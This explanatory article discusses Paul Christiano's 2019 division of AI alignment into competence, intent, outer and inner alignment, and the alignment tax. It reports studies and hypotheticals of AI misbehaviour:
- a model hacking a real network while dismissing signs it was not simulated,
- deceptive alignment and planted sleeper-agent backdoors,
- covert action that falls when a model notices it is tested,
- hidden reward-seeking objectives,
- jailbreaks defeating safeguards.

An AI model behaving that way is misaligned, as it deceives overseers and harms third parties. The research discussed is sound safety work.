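# Paul Christiano's 2019 talk on the AI alignment landscape and how it divides the problem

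## The talk and its first division: alignment, competence and coping with AI's effects

AI alignment is research that tries to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue what people want from them. Researchers disagree about its scope. Some include every question about how advanced AI could turn out well, while others include only the question of what an AI system is aiming at. In a 2019 talk, the researcher Paul Christiano drew these questions as a tree. Its root is the goal "Make AI go well", its branches divide that goal into smaller problems, and the lowest branches end in the techniques Christiano worked on.

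Christiano came to the subject from theoretical computer science, with a doctorate in learning theory from 2017. *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, 2019), published a month before the tree appeared in print, lists his positions: member of the safety team at OpenAI, research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and board member of Ought, a research non-profit. Bergal had sought him out as one of the field's relative optimists. He thought the evidence was too thin to justify confident pessimism, which put him at odds with researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older and more pessimistic group.

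Christiano gave the talk at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. On 13 October 2019 he posted the main slide to the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, as *AI alignment landscape* (2019), with links to the full slides and a video. In the post, which is only a few sentences long, he explained that the slide was meant to show where intent alignment (defined below) fits into making AI go well and where his own work fits into intent alignment. He added that he often wished people were clearer about some of these distinctions. EA Global posted a transcript of the talk to the EA Forum on 3 April 2020 as *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020).

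Rohin Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, summarised the talk for his weekly Alignment Newsletter. From the top down, the tree runs as follows:

1. Making AI go well divides into making AI competent, making AI aligned, and coping with the impacts of AI.
2. Under alignment, people can pay the "alignment tax", the extra cost of insisting on aligned systems, or reduce it.
3. Reducing the tax means either improving algorithms that people already know how to align, or finding ways to align the algorithms that already work best.
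4. Those algorithms may do planning, deduction or learning.
5. Aligning a learning algorithm takes outer alignment (choosing an objective that rewards the behaviour people want) and inner alignment (making sure the trained model robustly pursues that objective).
6. For outer alignment, a system can learn from a teacher, or it can go beyond what any teacher can do.
7. Going beyond the teacher could mean extrapolating from the cases the teacher covered, inferring what the teacher really values, or building a better teacher.

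At each division of the problem, Christiano followed one branch and left the others to other people. The rest of this section covers the first division, on which all the later ones depend.

### Training and objectives

A modern AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers set these numbers with an automatic procedure rather than by hand. They first choose an objective, which is a score that a computer can calculate for whatever the model does. The procedure then tries the model on one example after another, each time making small changes to the numbers that would have raised the score. For a language model, the first objective is usually the probability the model assigned to the actual next word in a text. Later it may be a rating from human judges. The procedure works only towards a high score on the examples. Two models with the same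 score can behave quite differently on an example that neither has seen, and developers can't tell from the score which of the two they have. So a person can know exactly what objective a model was trained on and still not know what, if anything, the model is trying to do.

### What intent alignment includes and leaves out

Christiano calls an AI system intent aligned when it is trying to do what its operator wants it to do. He published this definition in April 2018 and repeated it in nearly the same words in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan (2021). In the talk, he called intent alignment perhaps the minimum that anyone would want from an AI.

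Christiano compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what their employer wants. If the assistant buys apples because they believe the employer likes them, when the employer actually prefers oranges, Christiano still counts the assistant as aligned. The assistant is trying to get what the employer wants and is only mistaken about what that is. Learning more about the employer would make them a better assistant but not a more aligned one. In philosophical terms, Christiano means the definition *de dicto* (the assistant aims at whatever the employer wants, under that description) and not *de re* (the assistant aims at oranges, the thing the employer does want). An aligned assistant may also misread an instruction, or miss a harmful side effect because they don't know enough about the world or the employer's tastes. Christiano even allows that an aligned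 AI might build an unaligned one while trying to build an aligned one, so intent alignment does not by itself rule out disaster.

Finding out what the employer wants looks like a skill, but it falls partly within the definition of alignment. The employer also has wishes about how the assistant should find things out, and an aligned assistant tries to respect them. Whether to ask about the fruit depends on how much the choice matters, how sure the assistant already is, and how annoying the question would be. An aligned assistant can misjudge this but still cares whether the guess is right.

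People often use "alignment" for two stronger properties as well. The machine-learning researcher David Krueger calls one of them "holistic alignment", which means that a system and a person have the same ultimate values. Intent alignment requires much less, since an assistant can serve an employer faithfully without sharing the employer's politics or religion. The other property is doing what the person wants, which requires succeeding as well as trying. It is called "impact alignment" in a conversation with Shah that the Future of Life Institute published. The position there is that people ultimately care about impact alignment, but intent alignment is the better research target because what a system tries to do and whether it can do it can be studied separately.

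### The argument for treating competence separately

Competence, in this scheme, is how well a system achieves what it is trying to do. According to the Alignment Newsletter, Christiano counted even understanding humans well as competence, along with most work on reliability and robustness. One reason to treat competence separately is that many people already work on it. Most AI research aims at more capable systems, and a company that wants to sell one has a strong incentive to make it understand instructions and fail less often. An extra researcher who cares about the long-term outcome therefore adds little to this work, which few people in the field would dispute.

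The next step is that motivation does not improve along with competence. A system with the wrong aim gets better at pursuing it as it becomes more able. In the interview with Filan, Christiano described a world with ten bad employees for every living person, all doing work that people have come to depend on. Taking the work back would be hard because nothing else does it as cheaply, and because by the time people notice the problem, the systems may control the means people could have used to replace them. He thought a gradual loss of control more likely than a sudden revolt, and compared humanity to a very rich person whose instructions never lead to anything and who can't find out whom to hold responsible. This step is less secure than the one before it, because developers also lose customers if a system visibly pursues something the customers don't want, which gives them some reason to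 fix motivation too. The step holds only if the dangerous faults stay hidden in ordinary use.

Shah (2019), in *Separating beneficial AI into competence, alignment, and coping with impacts*, broadly endorsed the tree a month after Christiano posted it. He saw getting powerful systems with the right motivation as the major technical problem for long-term safety. He hoped such systems would check with people before taking unusual irreversible actions. If they do, the reliability of their other abilities matters less, and work on competence can wait. But he thought the motivation itself must still be reliable in new situations. He was also unsure that the upper levels of the tree would suit every kind of AI, such as powerful deductive algorithms.

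Shah had already compared this division with an older one, in which researchers first define the behaviour they want and then optimise for it. Under the older division, a small error in the definition can ruin everything because a strong optimiser will exploit it, whereas a system that is trying to help but makes mistakes will probably do limited damage. He could also imagine a person sincerely trying to help him, but not one who knew the optimal behaviour for his goals. He saw drawbacks in the new division too, since it was vague and researchers had done little work with it so far.

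Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI risk, disputed the last step. He argued that to avoid irreversible, high-impact acts, a system has to know which acts those are, and that depends on what people value. If it is only slightly unsure about human values, it can avoid anything that looks drastic on any plausible view of them, but if it is very unsure, almost everything will look drastic on some view, including doing nothing. Dai also objected that the division moves urgent problems, such as helping people understand their own values and defend them against manipulation by other AIs, into the "competence" half, where they sound optional. Christiano agreed that nobody should use a definition to settle priorities, and took back a remark in his 2018 post that the problems he had left out were much less urgent. He kept the division as a way of discussing different problems separately.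 That defence seems sound to me as far as it goes, but in making it he gives up the claim that all the urgent work lies on one side.

### "Trying", and a hard case

Christiano called the definition extremely imprecise, because "trying" has no exact meaning for a model, and hoped that research would turn up a sharper concept behind it. He rejected the idea that a model tries to do whatever its training objective rewards. His counterexample was that evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet people who use contraception are not trying and failing to maximise their offspring. He thought "what the operator wants" was even more troublesome. Krueger adds that nobody has a good way to determine the intentions of an opaque system. One can treat the system as if it had beliefs and desires and see which ones predict its behaviour, but if it reasons badly, several sets will fit equally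 well.

The difficulty arises when a system does harm while acting on a false belief. Suppose a company tests how well a model can break into computers, and tells the model that everything it can reach is simulated. But a mistake in the set-up has connected the model to the internet. The model comes across signs that its surroundings are real, gives them little weight, and breaks into a real business's network.

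On one reading, this case is like the assistant with the apples, because the model acted on a false belief its operator had supplied and did what the operator would have wanted if the belief had been true. But imagine that an employer tells an assistant that a house is a film set and asks for a broken window. The assistant arrives and finds fresh post on the mat and a warm kettle, which suggest that someone lives there. An assistant who cared about the employer's wishes would stop and telephone, since the employer plainly doesn't want a real burglary. One who notices the kettle and breaks the window anyway is trying to finish the job, not to do what the employer wants.

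Which reading fits depends on the pattern of the errors. If a model misjudges evidence about its surroundings equally often in both directions, it lacks competence. If it mostly dismisses evidence that it should stop, it is trying to finish the task rather than do what the operator wants. That would be a failure of intent, though a much less sinister one than plotting against its makers. A single break-in can't show which kind of failure occurred, so testers would have to vary the evidence over many trials and see which way the model errs. The case also raises a problem for Shah's argument. He expected well-motivated systems to check before taking drastic action. If failing to check counts as proof of bad motivation, that expectation can never turn out false, and it gives no assurance about any particular system until someone can establish its motives another way.

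### Coping with AI's effects

The third branch covers what may go wrong, or need managing, even when AI systems are competent and well-meaning. Much of it is policy and governance. Shah gave the example that debate over publishing GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, had helped researchers coordinate on when not to release a model.

Christiano considers this branch important in its own right. He told Filan that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future perhaps 10 or 20 per cent worse in expectation. That figure already allows for the chance of success; if alignment failed completely, the loss would be close to total. He called misalignment one of the worst single problems, but still a minority of the ways in which humanity may fall short of its potential.

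Some of the other dangers come from speed. Christiano expected changes that now take 20 to 50 years to eventually take a couple of years, and later a couple of months. A nuclear war during that time would look from outside like something AI had caused, much as one could blame the industrial revolution for nuclear weapons. He thought the later civilisation that faced such dangers, run mostly by AI systems, would largely have to deal with them itself. He worried more about the dangers of the early transition, because AI systems will not yet be competent enough to help much with them. He was most afraid for the process by which people work out what they want and how to live together. If machines do much of the thinking, that process may lead to a different outcome, and nobody will ask to try again because the people it shapes will be content with the result.

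This is close to the worry about human values that Dai saw being overlooked when it was grouped under "competence". Christiano described it in 2021 as a risk separate from alignment, which would put it on the third branch. But an AI that meant well and understood people perfectly would presumably avoid this damage, so the problem could belong on all three branches.

Andrew Critch and David Krueger raised a broader objection in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020). Researchers usually define alignment as a relation between one system and one person. Critch and Krueger start instead from delegation, in which any number of people hand over tasks to any number of AI systems, and treat one person with one system as a special case. Solving that case does not address the harm that systems do to third parties as they interact. Two rival companies might each have an AI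 that faithfully does what its owner wants, and competition between them might still create risks that neither owner would have chosen. It is also unclear what it would mean for many systems to be "aligned" with many people who disagree, whereas people have long experience of one group delegating to another.

Replying to a related post by Critch, Christiano totally agreed that many important problems would remain even if people could align AI. He doubted that the many-party case needed separate technical work first, since a solution for one person and one system might bring default ways of approaching it. Shah defended the same order of work in more detail in December 2020. He argued that the one-to-one problem is well defined and that researchers can study it in advance without guessing what governments will do. Solving it would also help with the larger problem, because people who want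 a fair outcome among many parties could then build a system that aims at fairness as humans understand it. He thought the remaining problems suit governments, courts, police and antitrust authorities better than technical researchers. He placed that work on the tree's third branch and supported the people doing it.

Shah guessed that Critch would disagree most with the part about institutions, which is also the part most vulnerable if Christiano's own forecast is right. An antitrust case can take years. If a couple of months eventually bring as much change as decades do now, courts and regulators will be ruling on conditions that no longer exist unless they speed up too, and working out how they could do that may take technical research.

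## The alignment tax: paying it or reducing it

In Christiano's tree, the next division under alignment concerns the alignment tax, the extra cost of insisting on an aligned system. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on a forum for AI and rationality, counts developers' time, extra computing and lost performance as part of this cost. The entry describes two limits. With "No Tax", an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With "Max Tax", aligning a system destroys all of its usefulness, so people have to choose between unaligned AI and no AI.

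The idea is older than the talk. The EA Forum's *Alignment tax* refers readers to a February 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, which compares two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One takes every shortcut and builds an unaligned superintelligence. The other hurries where it can, but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25 per cent. Yudkowsky claimed that the careful project would normally take at least 50 per cent longer or two years longer, whichever is less. If the reckless project took two years, the careful one would take at least three, and if it took ten, at least twelve.

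Yudkowsky argued partly from other kinds of engineering. NASA has written almost bug-free code for some projects, at a hundred times the usual cost per line, and most of the cost of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding. He also listed delays he expected in AI itself, such as longer tests, human reviewers who limit how fast a system can act, and a readiness to stop work whenever something unexpected happens. The comparisons make some delay likely but don't show how long it would be, since he chose fields where safety is known to be expensive. On the other hand, 25 per cent is a low chance of success to aim for, and a project that wanted to be nearly certain would presumably need longer still.

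### What a rule changes and what research changes

Suppose an unaligned system costs 100 to build and an equally capable aligned one costs 130, so the alignment tax is 30. Customers who can't tell the two apart will buy the cheaper one.

If a government requires every developer to build the aligned kind, the system still costs 130, but no law-abiding rival can undercut it at 100. Customers pay the extra 30, and anyone who values the system at less than 130 goes without it. A developer who secretly breaks the rule, or who is beyond the government's reach, can still save 30 by building the unaligned kind.

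Suppose instead that there is no rule, but research cuts the cost of the aligned system from 130 to 105. Rivals can still undercut it, but only by 5. Some customers will pay 5 more for a system they trust, and a developer who worries about the risk might absorb the difference. The same research would also make a rule easier to pass and enforce, because the rule would cost the public less and breaking it would save a developer only 5.

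Christiano calls the first approach paying the tax. It includes persuading a single company or government to accept the tax and helping many of them agree to accept it together. The second approach, where he put his own effort, is reducing the tax. Paying the tax can involve technical work as well as politics. Shah gave the example of researchers developing ways to detect machine-written text because of worries about publishing GPT-2.

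### Whether developers will pay

The case for reducing the tax is based on competition. If aligned systems cost much more than unaligned ones, developers who pay the extra cost will lose customers and investors to those who don't, and most of the AI in use will be unaligned. The aim is therefore to make aligned methods competitive, meaning they cost and perform about the same as the best unaligned ones.

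This argument assumes that customers won't pay extra for alignment. That is doubtful when faults are visible, since nobody wants an assistant that plainly works against them, but much more plausible when faults stay hidden until later or harm other people. The argument also assumes that rivals are close behind, because a developer with a long lead can give up some of it to work on safety. And it is much stronger for a large tax than for a small one. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese company competing closely with OpenAI, gave its 2025 model R1 a second round of training, partly to make it harmless. So competition did not stop DeepSeek from paying some alignment tax. But the paper also cites a test in which automatically generated prompts got past R1's safeguards every time, so the training did not provide much protection.

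Hubinger (2020), then at MIRI, introduced a distinction between training competitiveness and performance competitiveness in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. A method is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing that lead. It is performance competitive if the finished system can do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. Training a system by trial and error in a rich simulated world might not be training competitive, because the experience it needs could take far more resources to produce than text for a language model. A system that imitates people breaking hard questions into easier ones might not be performance competitive, if some questions need a sudden insight that no series of small steps can replace.

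In the invented example, the whole tax of 30 is a training cost, because the two systems are equally capable. A subsidy or a long lead could cover it. Neither would help with a system that is cheap to train but can't do the work. Requiring everyone to use such a system would come close to a ban.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, responded favourably. In November Amodei set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models would have to assess risks, allow outside testing and admit evaluators into their companies, and the government could block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model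 to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

The wait is a tax in time that a law would impose on every developer it covers. If a company hypothetically took six months to finish each new generation of models, a wait of 60 to 90 days would add between a third and a half to that time. The upper end equals Yudkowsky's 50 per cent, not counting the alignment work itself. The wait doesn't align a model by itself, so it is worthwhile only if developers and evaluators use the time to find faults and then act on them.

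By 1 December the proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had already answered the September call by asking why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). A company can wait 90 days on its own, but it would bear the whole burden while its rivals carried on, which is the reason for wanting a rule that binds them all. Sacks's question is harder to answer for precautions that burden a company little, because it could take them without waiting for its rivals.

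In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but asked why the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. His criticism concerned the September essay, but it is also relevant to the later plan. If every company waits 90 days after reaching the same level, the leader keeps its lead, and the fixed cost of assessments burdens small companies most. Axios reported in December that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to suit itself. A rule that protects the leading company can still reduce the danger, so the leader's interest in it doesn't determine whether the rule is good, but it is a reason for someone else to set the terms.

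### What safety training costs in practice

Researchers have measured one part of the tax by testing a model's abilities before and after safety training. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, credit Amanda Askell and colleagues with the first study, in 2021. In 2022 OpenAI found that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human ratings, had lost some abilities, and reduced the loss by mixing text like GPT-3's original training data into the new training. Later work found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025). Merging the adjustable numbers of different models reduced these losses most but did not eliminate them.

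More recent studies look at reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Huang and colleagues trained one of these models, s1.1-32B, with five passes over 1,000 examples of safe replies to harmful questions. They compared two sets of examples: their own DirectRefusal, in which each reply has short, fixed reasoning followed by a refusal, and SafeChain, in which the reasoning is long and deals with the particular question. They tested the model on mathematics and graduate-level science, and separately on 1,000 harmful prompts.

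| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model, before safety training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on the refusal examples nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before it was trained to reason. The training took only about 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and 15 with SafeChain on eight high-end chips, so almost all of the alignment tax was lost performance. Losing performance did not always make a model safer, either. On LIMO32B, another reasoning model, SafeChain lowered science accuracy from 49.5 to 41.4 per cent, while harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent.

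Training a third model, made by DeepSeek, on SafeChain lowered its science accuracy by only one percentage point. SafeChain's examples came from a related DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suspected that examples in a model's own style do less damage. Xie and colleagues tested this by having a smaller relative of s1.1-32B rephrase safety examples in its own words before training on them. Training on the original DirectRefusal examples reduced its average reasoning accuracy from 57.8 to 18.5 per cent, while training on the rephrased ones reduced it only to 48.7 per cent. Both versions raised its average safety score from 38.3 per cent to above 96 per cent. Rephrasing helped much less with a dataset called STAR-1, where it raised accuracy after training from 40.7 to 44.1 per cent. Still, much of the damage evidently came from the way people had written the examples, and developers can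 change that easily.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the alignment tax as the drop in a model's average score on harmless reasoning tasks, or zero if the score doesn't drop. Its method trains for safety and reasoning together. At each step, it removes any part of the safety update that would work against the reasoning update. For example, suppose a model has only two parameters, and its reasoning improves when the second rises. If the safety update would raise the first by 3 and lower the second by 1, the method keeps only the rise of 3.

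Sun and colleagues report that this effectively eliminates the tax in models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. The mathematical guarantee holds only to a first approximation, for small steps, and protects only the kinds of reasoning included in the training. The method also needs extra reasoning problems and another model to grade the safety of the answers, so in Hubinger's terms, a developer gives up less performance but spends more on training.

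All these studies measure something much narrower than Christiano's tax. They train a model to refuse harmful requests, which it could do perfectly while pursuing aims that its operator would reject. They also compare one model before and after a particular kind of training, whereas Christiano compares the best unaligned system with an equally capable aligned one and counts the research needed to build the aligned one. The measured tax could therefore fall to zero even if nobody knew how to align a powerful system. It could also be large only because the training was crude. These results are good evidence that research can cut a tax of this kind quickly, but they don't show how large Christiano's is.

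### Planning, deduction and learning

These studies keep the algorithm that already works best and try to reduce the tax on making it safe. Another way to reduce the tax is to start with an algorithm that is easier to align and make it more capable. Christiano contrasted systems that act on beliefs people can read with opaque systems that developers shape only by optimising them. Someone who thinks the readable kind is easier to align can lower the tax by narrowing the gap in capability. He said this view was not very uncommon among academics, and attributed it to MIRI as well. The drawback of this approach is that the opaque systems keep improving in the meantime. Christiano mostly tried to align existing kinds of algorithm, for instance with amplification, his proposal for building a stronger teacher out of a person and several copies of an AI.

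The next level of the tree divides algorithms into planning, deduction and learning. A planning algorithm compares possible actions and picks the one it rates highest. It goes wrong if it rates actions by a standard that isn't what people want, as when a delivery planner that counts only minutes sends lorries past a school. Christiano also mentioned a subtler fault, in which a planner implicitly uses the wrong decision theory, or rule for turning beliefs and goals into choices. Suppose two companies run identical planners that must each decide whether to cooperate with the other. Under one decision theory, a planner treats the other's choice as fixed and exploits it, while under another it cooperates because identical planners will choose alike. Either theory could lead a planner with the right goals to do something its owner thinks foolish.

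It is less clear how deduction could be misaligned, since a valid deduction draws out only what already follows from its axioms. Christiano said little about this except that the failures might be more subtle. Shah, writing in December 2020, was fairly confident that Christiano did mean deduction and not induction (prediction from past data), although Christiano had also written about dangers in an idealised form of induction. Shah argued that if perfect reasoning from the axioms leads to a bad result, then people chose the wrong axioms or rules, which is still a problem. The usual worry about a system that perfectly maximises its reward has the same form, since the fault lies in the reward people chose. Shah thought a program that only proves theorems is probably safe because it takes no high-impact actions, not because it is aligned.

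Shah's reply shows that a deductive system can be dangerous, but the danger looks much like the planner's. In both cases, people have written down the wrong thing and the system follows it. Learning adds a different problem because nobody writes down the rule that the finished model follows, so the model may pursue an aim that merely happened to score well in training.

Shah doubted whether the tree suits systems not based on learning, because the type of algorithm first appears at this level, after the main divisions. He thought that whether those divisions suit a powerful deductive system would depend on how it became powerful, and he wanted researchers to describe such systems concretely. The reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 make the doubt less pressing for now. They write out plans and chains of deduction, but they learned to do both through training, so aligning their planning or deduction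 means aligning a learned model.

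## Outer and inner alignment

Christiano separates outer alignment, which means choosing a good objective, from inner alignment, which means training a model that keeps pursuing that objective in new situations. He separates them because nobody writes the rule that a learned model follows, so alignment can fail even when the objective is good.

### A maze with a red arrow

Suppose developers train a model to get out of mazes. It scores 1 for reaching the exit and 0 otherwise. In every training maze, a red arrow happens to mark the exit.

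If a red arrow marks the exit in every training maze, the model could learn to go to the exit or to the arrow. Both rules always earn the same score, and training on more mazes of the same kind wouldn't change that. Which rule the model learns depends on factors the developers didn't choose, such as which pattern is easier for this kind of model to learn. A patch of red is probably easier to recognise than an exit.

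The developers then test the model in mazes where the arrow is placed at random. If the model still reaches the exit, it learned the rule they wanted. If it wanders and reaches neither the exit nor the arrow, its skill has failed in unfamiliar mazes, which is a problem of competence. But it may also avoid every dead end, go straight to the arrow and stop there, in which case it still navigates well but to the wrong place.

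That last result is a failure of inner alignment. The objective was right, since it gave the model 0 for stopping at the arrow. If the developers had rewarded reaching the arrow because they assumed that arrows always mark exits, the same behaviour would have scored 1 and been a failure of outer alignment.

### The origin of the terms

The terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which appeared four months before Christiano posted his slide. Its subject is narrower than his. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possibilities for one that scores high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did all the searching. Training is an optimizer, because it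 searches for good settings of a model's numbers. It may sometimes produce a model that is also an optimizer, which Hubinger and colleagues named a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below".

In *What's been happening in AI alignment?*, Shah illustrated this with a search for a computer program that plays noughts and crosses well. The first good programs follow rules of thumb, such as starting in the centre. Eventually the search, which is itself an optimizer, finds another optimizer: a program that looks through the possible moves and picks the best one. If someone then sets that program to play Connect Four, it may keep trying to get three in a row when it needs four.

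A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself searches for options that do well on some objective, which arises in training and isn't written by a programmer. Hubinger and colleagues defined inner alignment as closing the gap between this objective and the one used in training, and outer alignment as closing the gap between the training objective and what the programmers intended. In their maze example, an agent learns to reach doors that are always red in training but blue afterwards. An agent that then heads for other red things has an inner alignment problem in their sense only if it works by search, for instance by comparing routes and choosing one that ends at something red. If training only gave it a habit of turning towards red, it has no internal objective that could differ from the training objective.

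Christiano's inner alignment problem also includes the habit, because he defines inner alignment as requiring only that the model robustly pursue the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues thought developers might avoid the inner problem by preventing mesa-optimizers from arising, but said the conditions that produce them were very poorly understood. Preventing mesa-optimizers would not eliminate the problem as Christiano defines it, since a model that never searches can still run to the arrow.

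In November 2020 Hubinger tried to make the vocabulary clearer in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (Hubinger, 2020). A system's behavioural objective is what it appears to be pursuing, judging by its behaviour. A model has "objective robustness" if its behavioural objective still matches the training objective in new situations, which is what Christiano calls inner alignment. Hubinger kept "inner alignment" for the special case of a mesa-optimizer, and used "capability robustness" to mean that a model remains capable in new situations.

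The new terms also covered deceptive alignment, in which a model understands the training objective and pursues it only as a means to some other goal. Hubinger classed this as an inner alignment problem if deception requires a mesa-optimizer, and otherwise as a failure of objective robustness. Either way, he considered it a problem with what the model is trying to do rather than with its skill.

One reader commented on Hubinger's post that performance would probably rise smoothly with more computing power, data and model size, with no clear divide between the two kinds of robustness. The maze makes the divide look sharp because the exit and the arrow are in different places. But if an assistant gives a customer a flattering and false answer to an unfamiliar question, we can't tell from the answer alone whether it lacked the facts or was seeking approval.

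### Experiments on goal misgeneralization

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports a real version of the thought experiment, using agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character starts at the left of a level and jumps over obstacles and enemies to reach a coin worth 10 points. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 automatically generated levels with the coin always at the far right, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still jumped and dodged well, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

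The researchers distinguished these runs from ones that showed a loss of skill, in which the agent died or got stuck. They also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. The more such levels they included, the less often an agent missed the coin and ran to the end.

In another of their games, agents earned rewards by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents kept collecting keys they had no use for.

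Shah, by then at DeepMind, worked with Varma and other colleagues on *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which describes a similar failure in the language model Gopher. They gave Gopher ten worked examples in which the model asked for the values of two unknown letters before working out a sum. When they gave it a sum with no unknown letters, it often asked a pointless question first, such as what 6 was. They could see that Gopher had learned the wrong lesson without knowing whether it was searching for anything, which is a reason to prefer Christiano's wider sense.

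These experiments show that a model can learn the wrong goal even when every score is correct. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers designed the training so that two goals would earn the same scores. The researchers also knew which object to move to tell the two goals apart. In a large language model's training, many goals probably earn the same scores without anyone noticing, and developers can't tell them apart by varying something they haven't thought of.

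### Adversarial training, transparency and verification

Christiano's slide lists these three techniques under inner alignment, though researchers had mostly studied them as ways to make systems more reliable in general. They also belong there because, as Shah argued, a system's motives must be reliable even if work on its skills can wait.

In adversarial training, a person or another AI looks for situations where the model behaves badly, and the developers penalise the model for it. In the maze example, the adversary would move the arrow. For an assistant, Shah suggested, it might look for situations where the assistant deceives its user. To remove the fault completely, the adversary would have to find every such situation, or enough of them that the model stops misbehaving in the rest too.

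There are some situations that no adversary can create. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) argues that the central difficulty is that developers can't safely and directly test whether they have given a model safe motivations. The most important case is one where the model really could take control, and nobody can set that up as a test. Developers can simulate it, but a capable model may notice the simulation.

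In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to behave badly whenever a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. They then looked for other prompts that also produced the bad behaviour and trained the models not to misbehave on them. The models stopped misbehaving on those prompts but still misbehaved almost every time the trigger appeared. They had learned to recognise the trigger more precisely. The result shows that adversarial training may fail to remove bad behaviour, but not that training would produce it by accident, since the researchers had planted it.

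Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) had more success with a related method in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They taught OpenAI's model o3 to reason about written rules against covert action, and the share of tests in which it acted covertly fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the model remarked more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert action less likely. The improvement outside tests may therefore be smaller, and the figures don't show by how much.

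Transparency means examining how a model reaches its decisions, not just the decisions themselves. With a good enough tool, developers could see whether the maze-runner was heading for the exit or the arrow before anyone moved the arrow. In 2019 Matthew Barnett objected that a deceptive model could adapt to fool such tools, so the checker would have to be about as intelligent as the model. Hubinger replied that the tools only have to stop deception from developing, not catch every deceptive model, and that this is much easier if deception develops slowly. Shah agreed with him. A weakness of this reply is that developers who penalise a model whenever the tool finds something also reward any change that hides it from the tool.

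In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model a hidden aim, pleasing the automatic graders used in training, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's inner workings and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only question the model, failed. Transparency evidently had practical value by 2025. However, the teams knew there was something to find, which auditors of an ordinary model wouldn't know.

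Shah said transparency is useful for everything, not only inner alignment, because it can help an adversary find bad situations and help a teacher give better feedback.

Verification would mathematically prove that a model behaves in a certain way on every input of some kind, for example that the maze-runner reaches the exit of every maze up to a certain size. Shah was unsure whether anyone was optimistic about proving that an agent reliably pursues its objective. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proved minimum accuracies for 151 very small models that pick the largest of several numbers. Large models are harder partly because of their size, but the greater obstacle is deciding what to prove, since "tries to do what its operator wants" has no exact meaning, unlike "picks the largest number". Better automatic theorem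 provers would help with the proofs but not with deciding what to prove.

### Objections to the division

Ngo (2022) found the distinction so hard to define that he gave three and a half definitions of it in *Outer vs inner misalignment*. Under the first, competent but undesirable behaviour is outer misalignment if the original reward function would give it a high score, and inner misalignment if it would give it a low one. Ngo called this a solid starting point and treated the later definitions as refinements, each useful for different purposes.

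Even the rough definitions that people use in passing differ:

| Source | Outer alignment | Inner alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | The training objective matches the programmers' goal | A searching model's own objective matches the training objective |
| Christiano | The objective rewards the behaviour people want | The model robustly pursues that objective |
| Ngo | The reward function captures human preferences | The model tries to act in accordance with human preferences |

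Christiano's and Ngo's definitions of inner alignment lead to different conclusions when a model learns the right thing from a faulty objective. Suppose developers want a model to head for the exit but reward it for reaching the arrow, and it learns to head for the exit anyway. Inner alignment has failed by Christiano's definition, because the model doesn't pursue the objective, but has succeeded by Ngo's.

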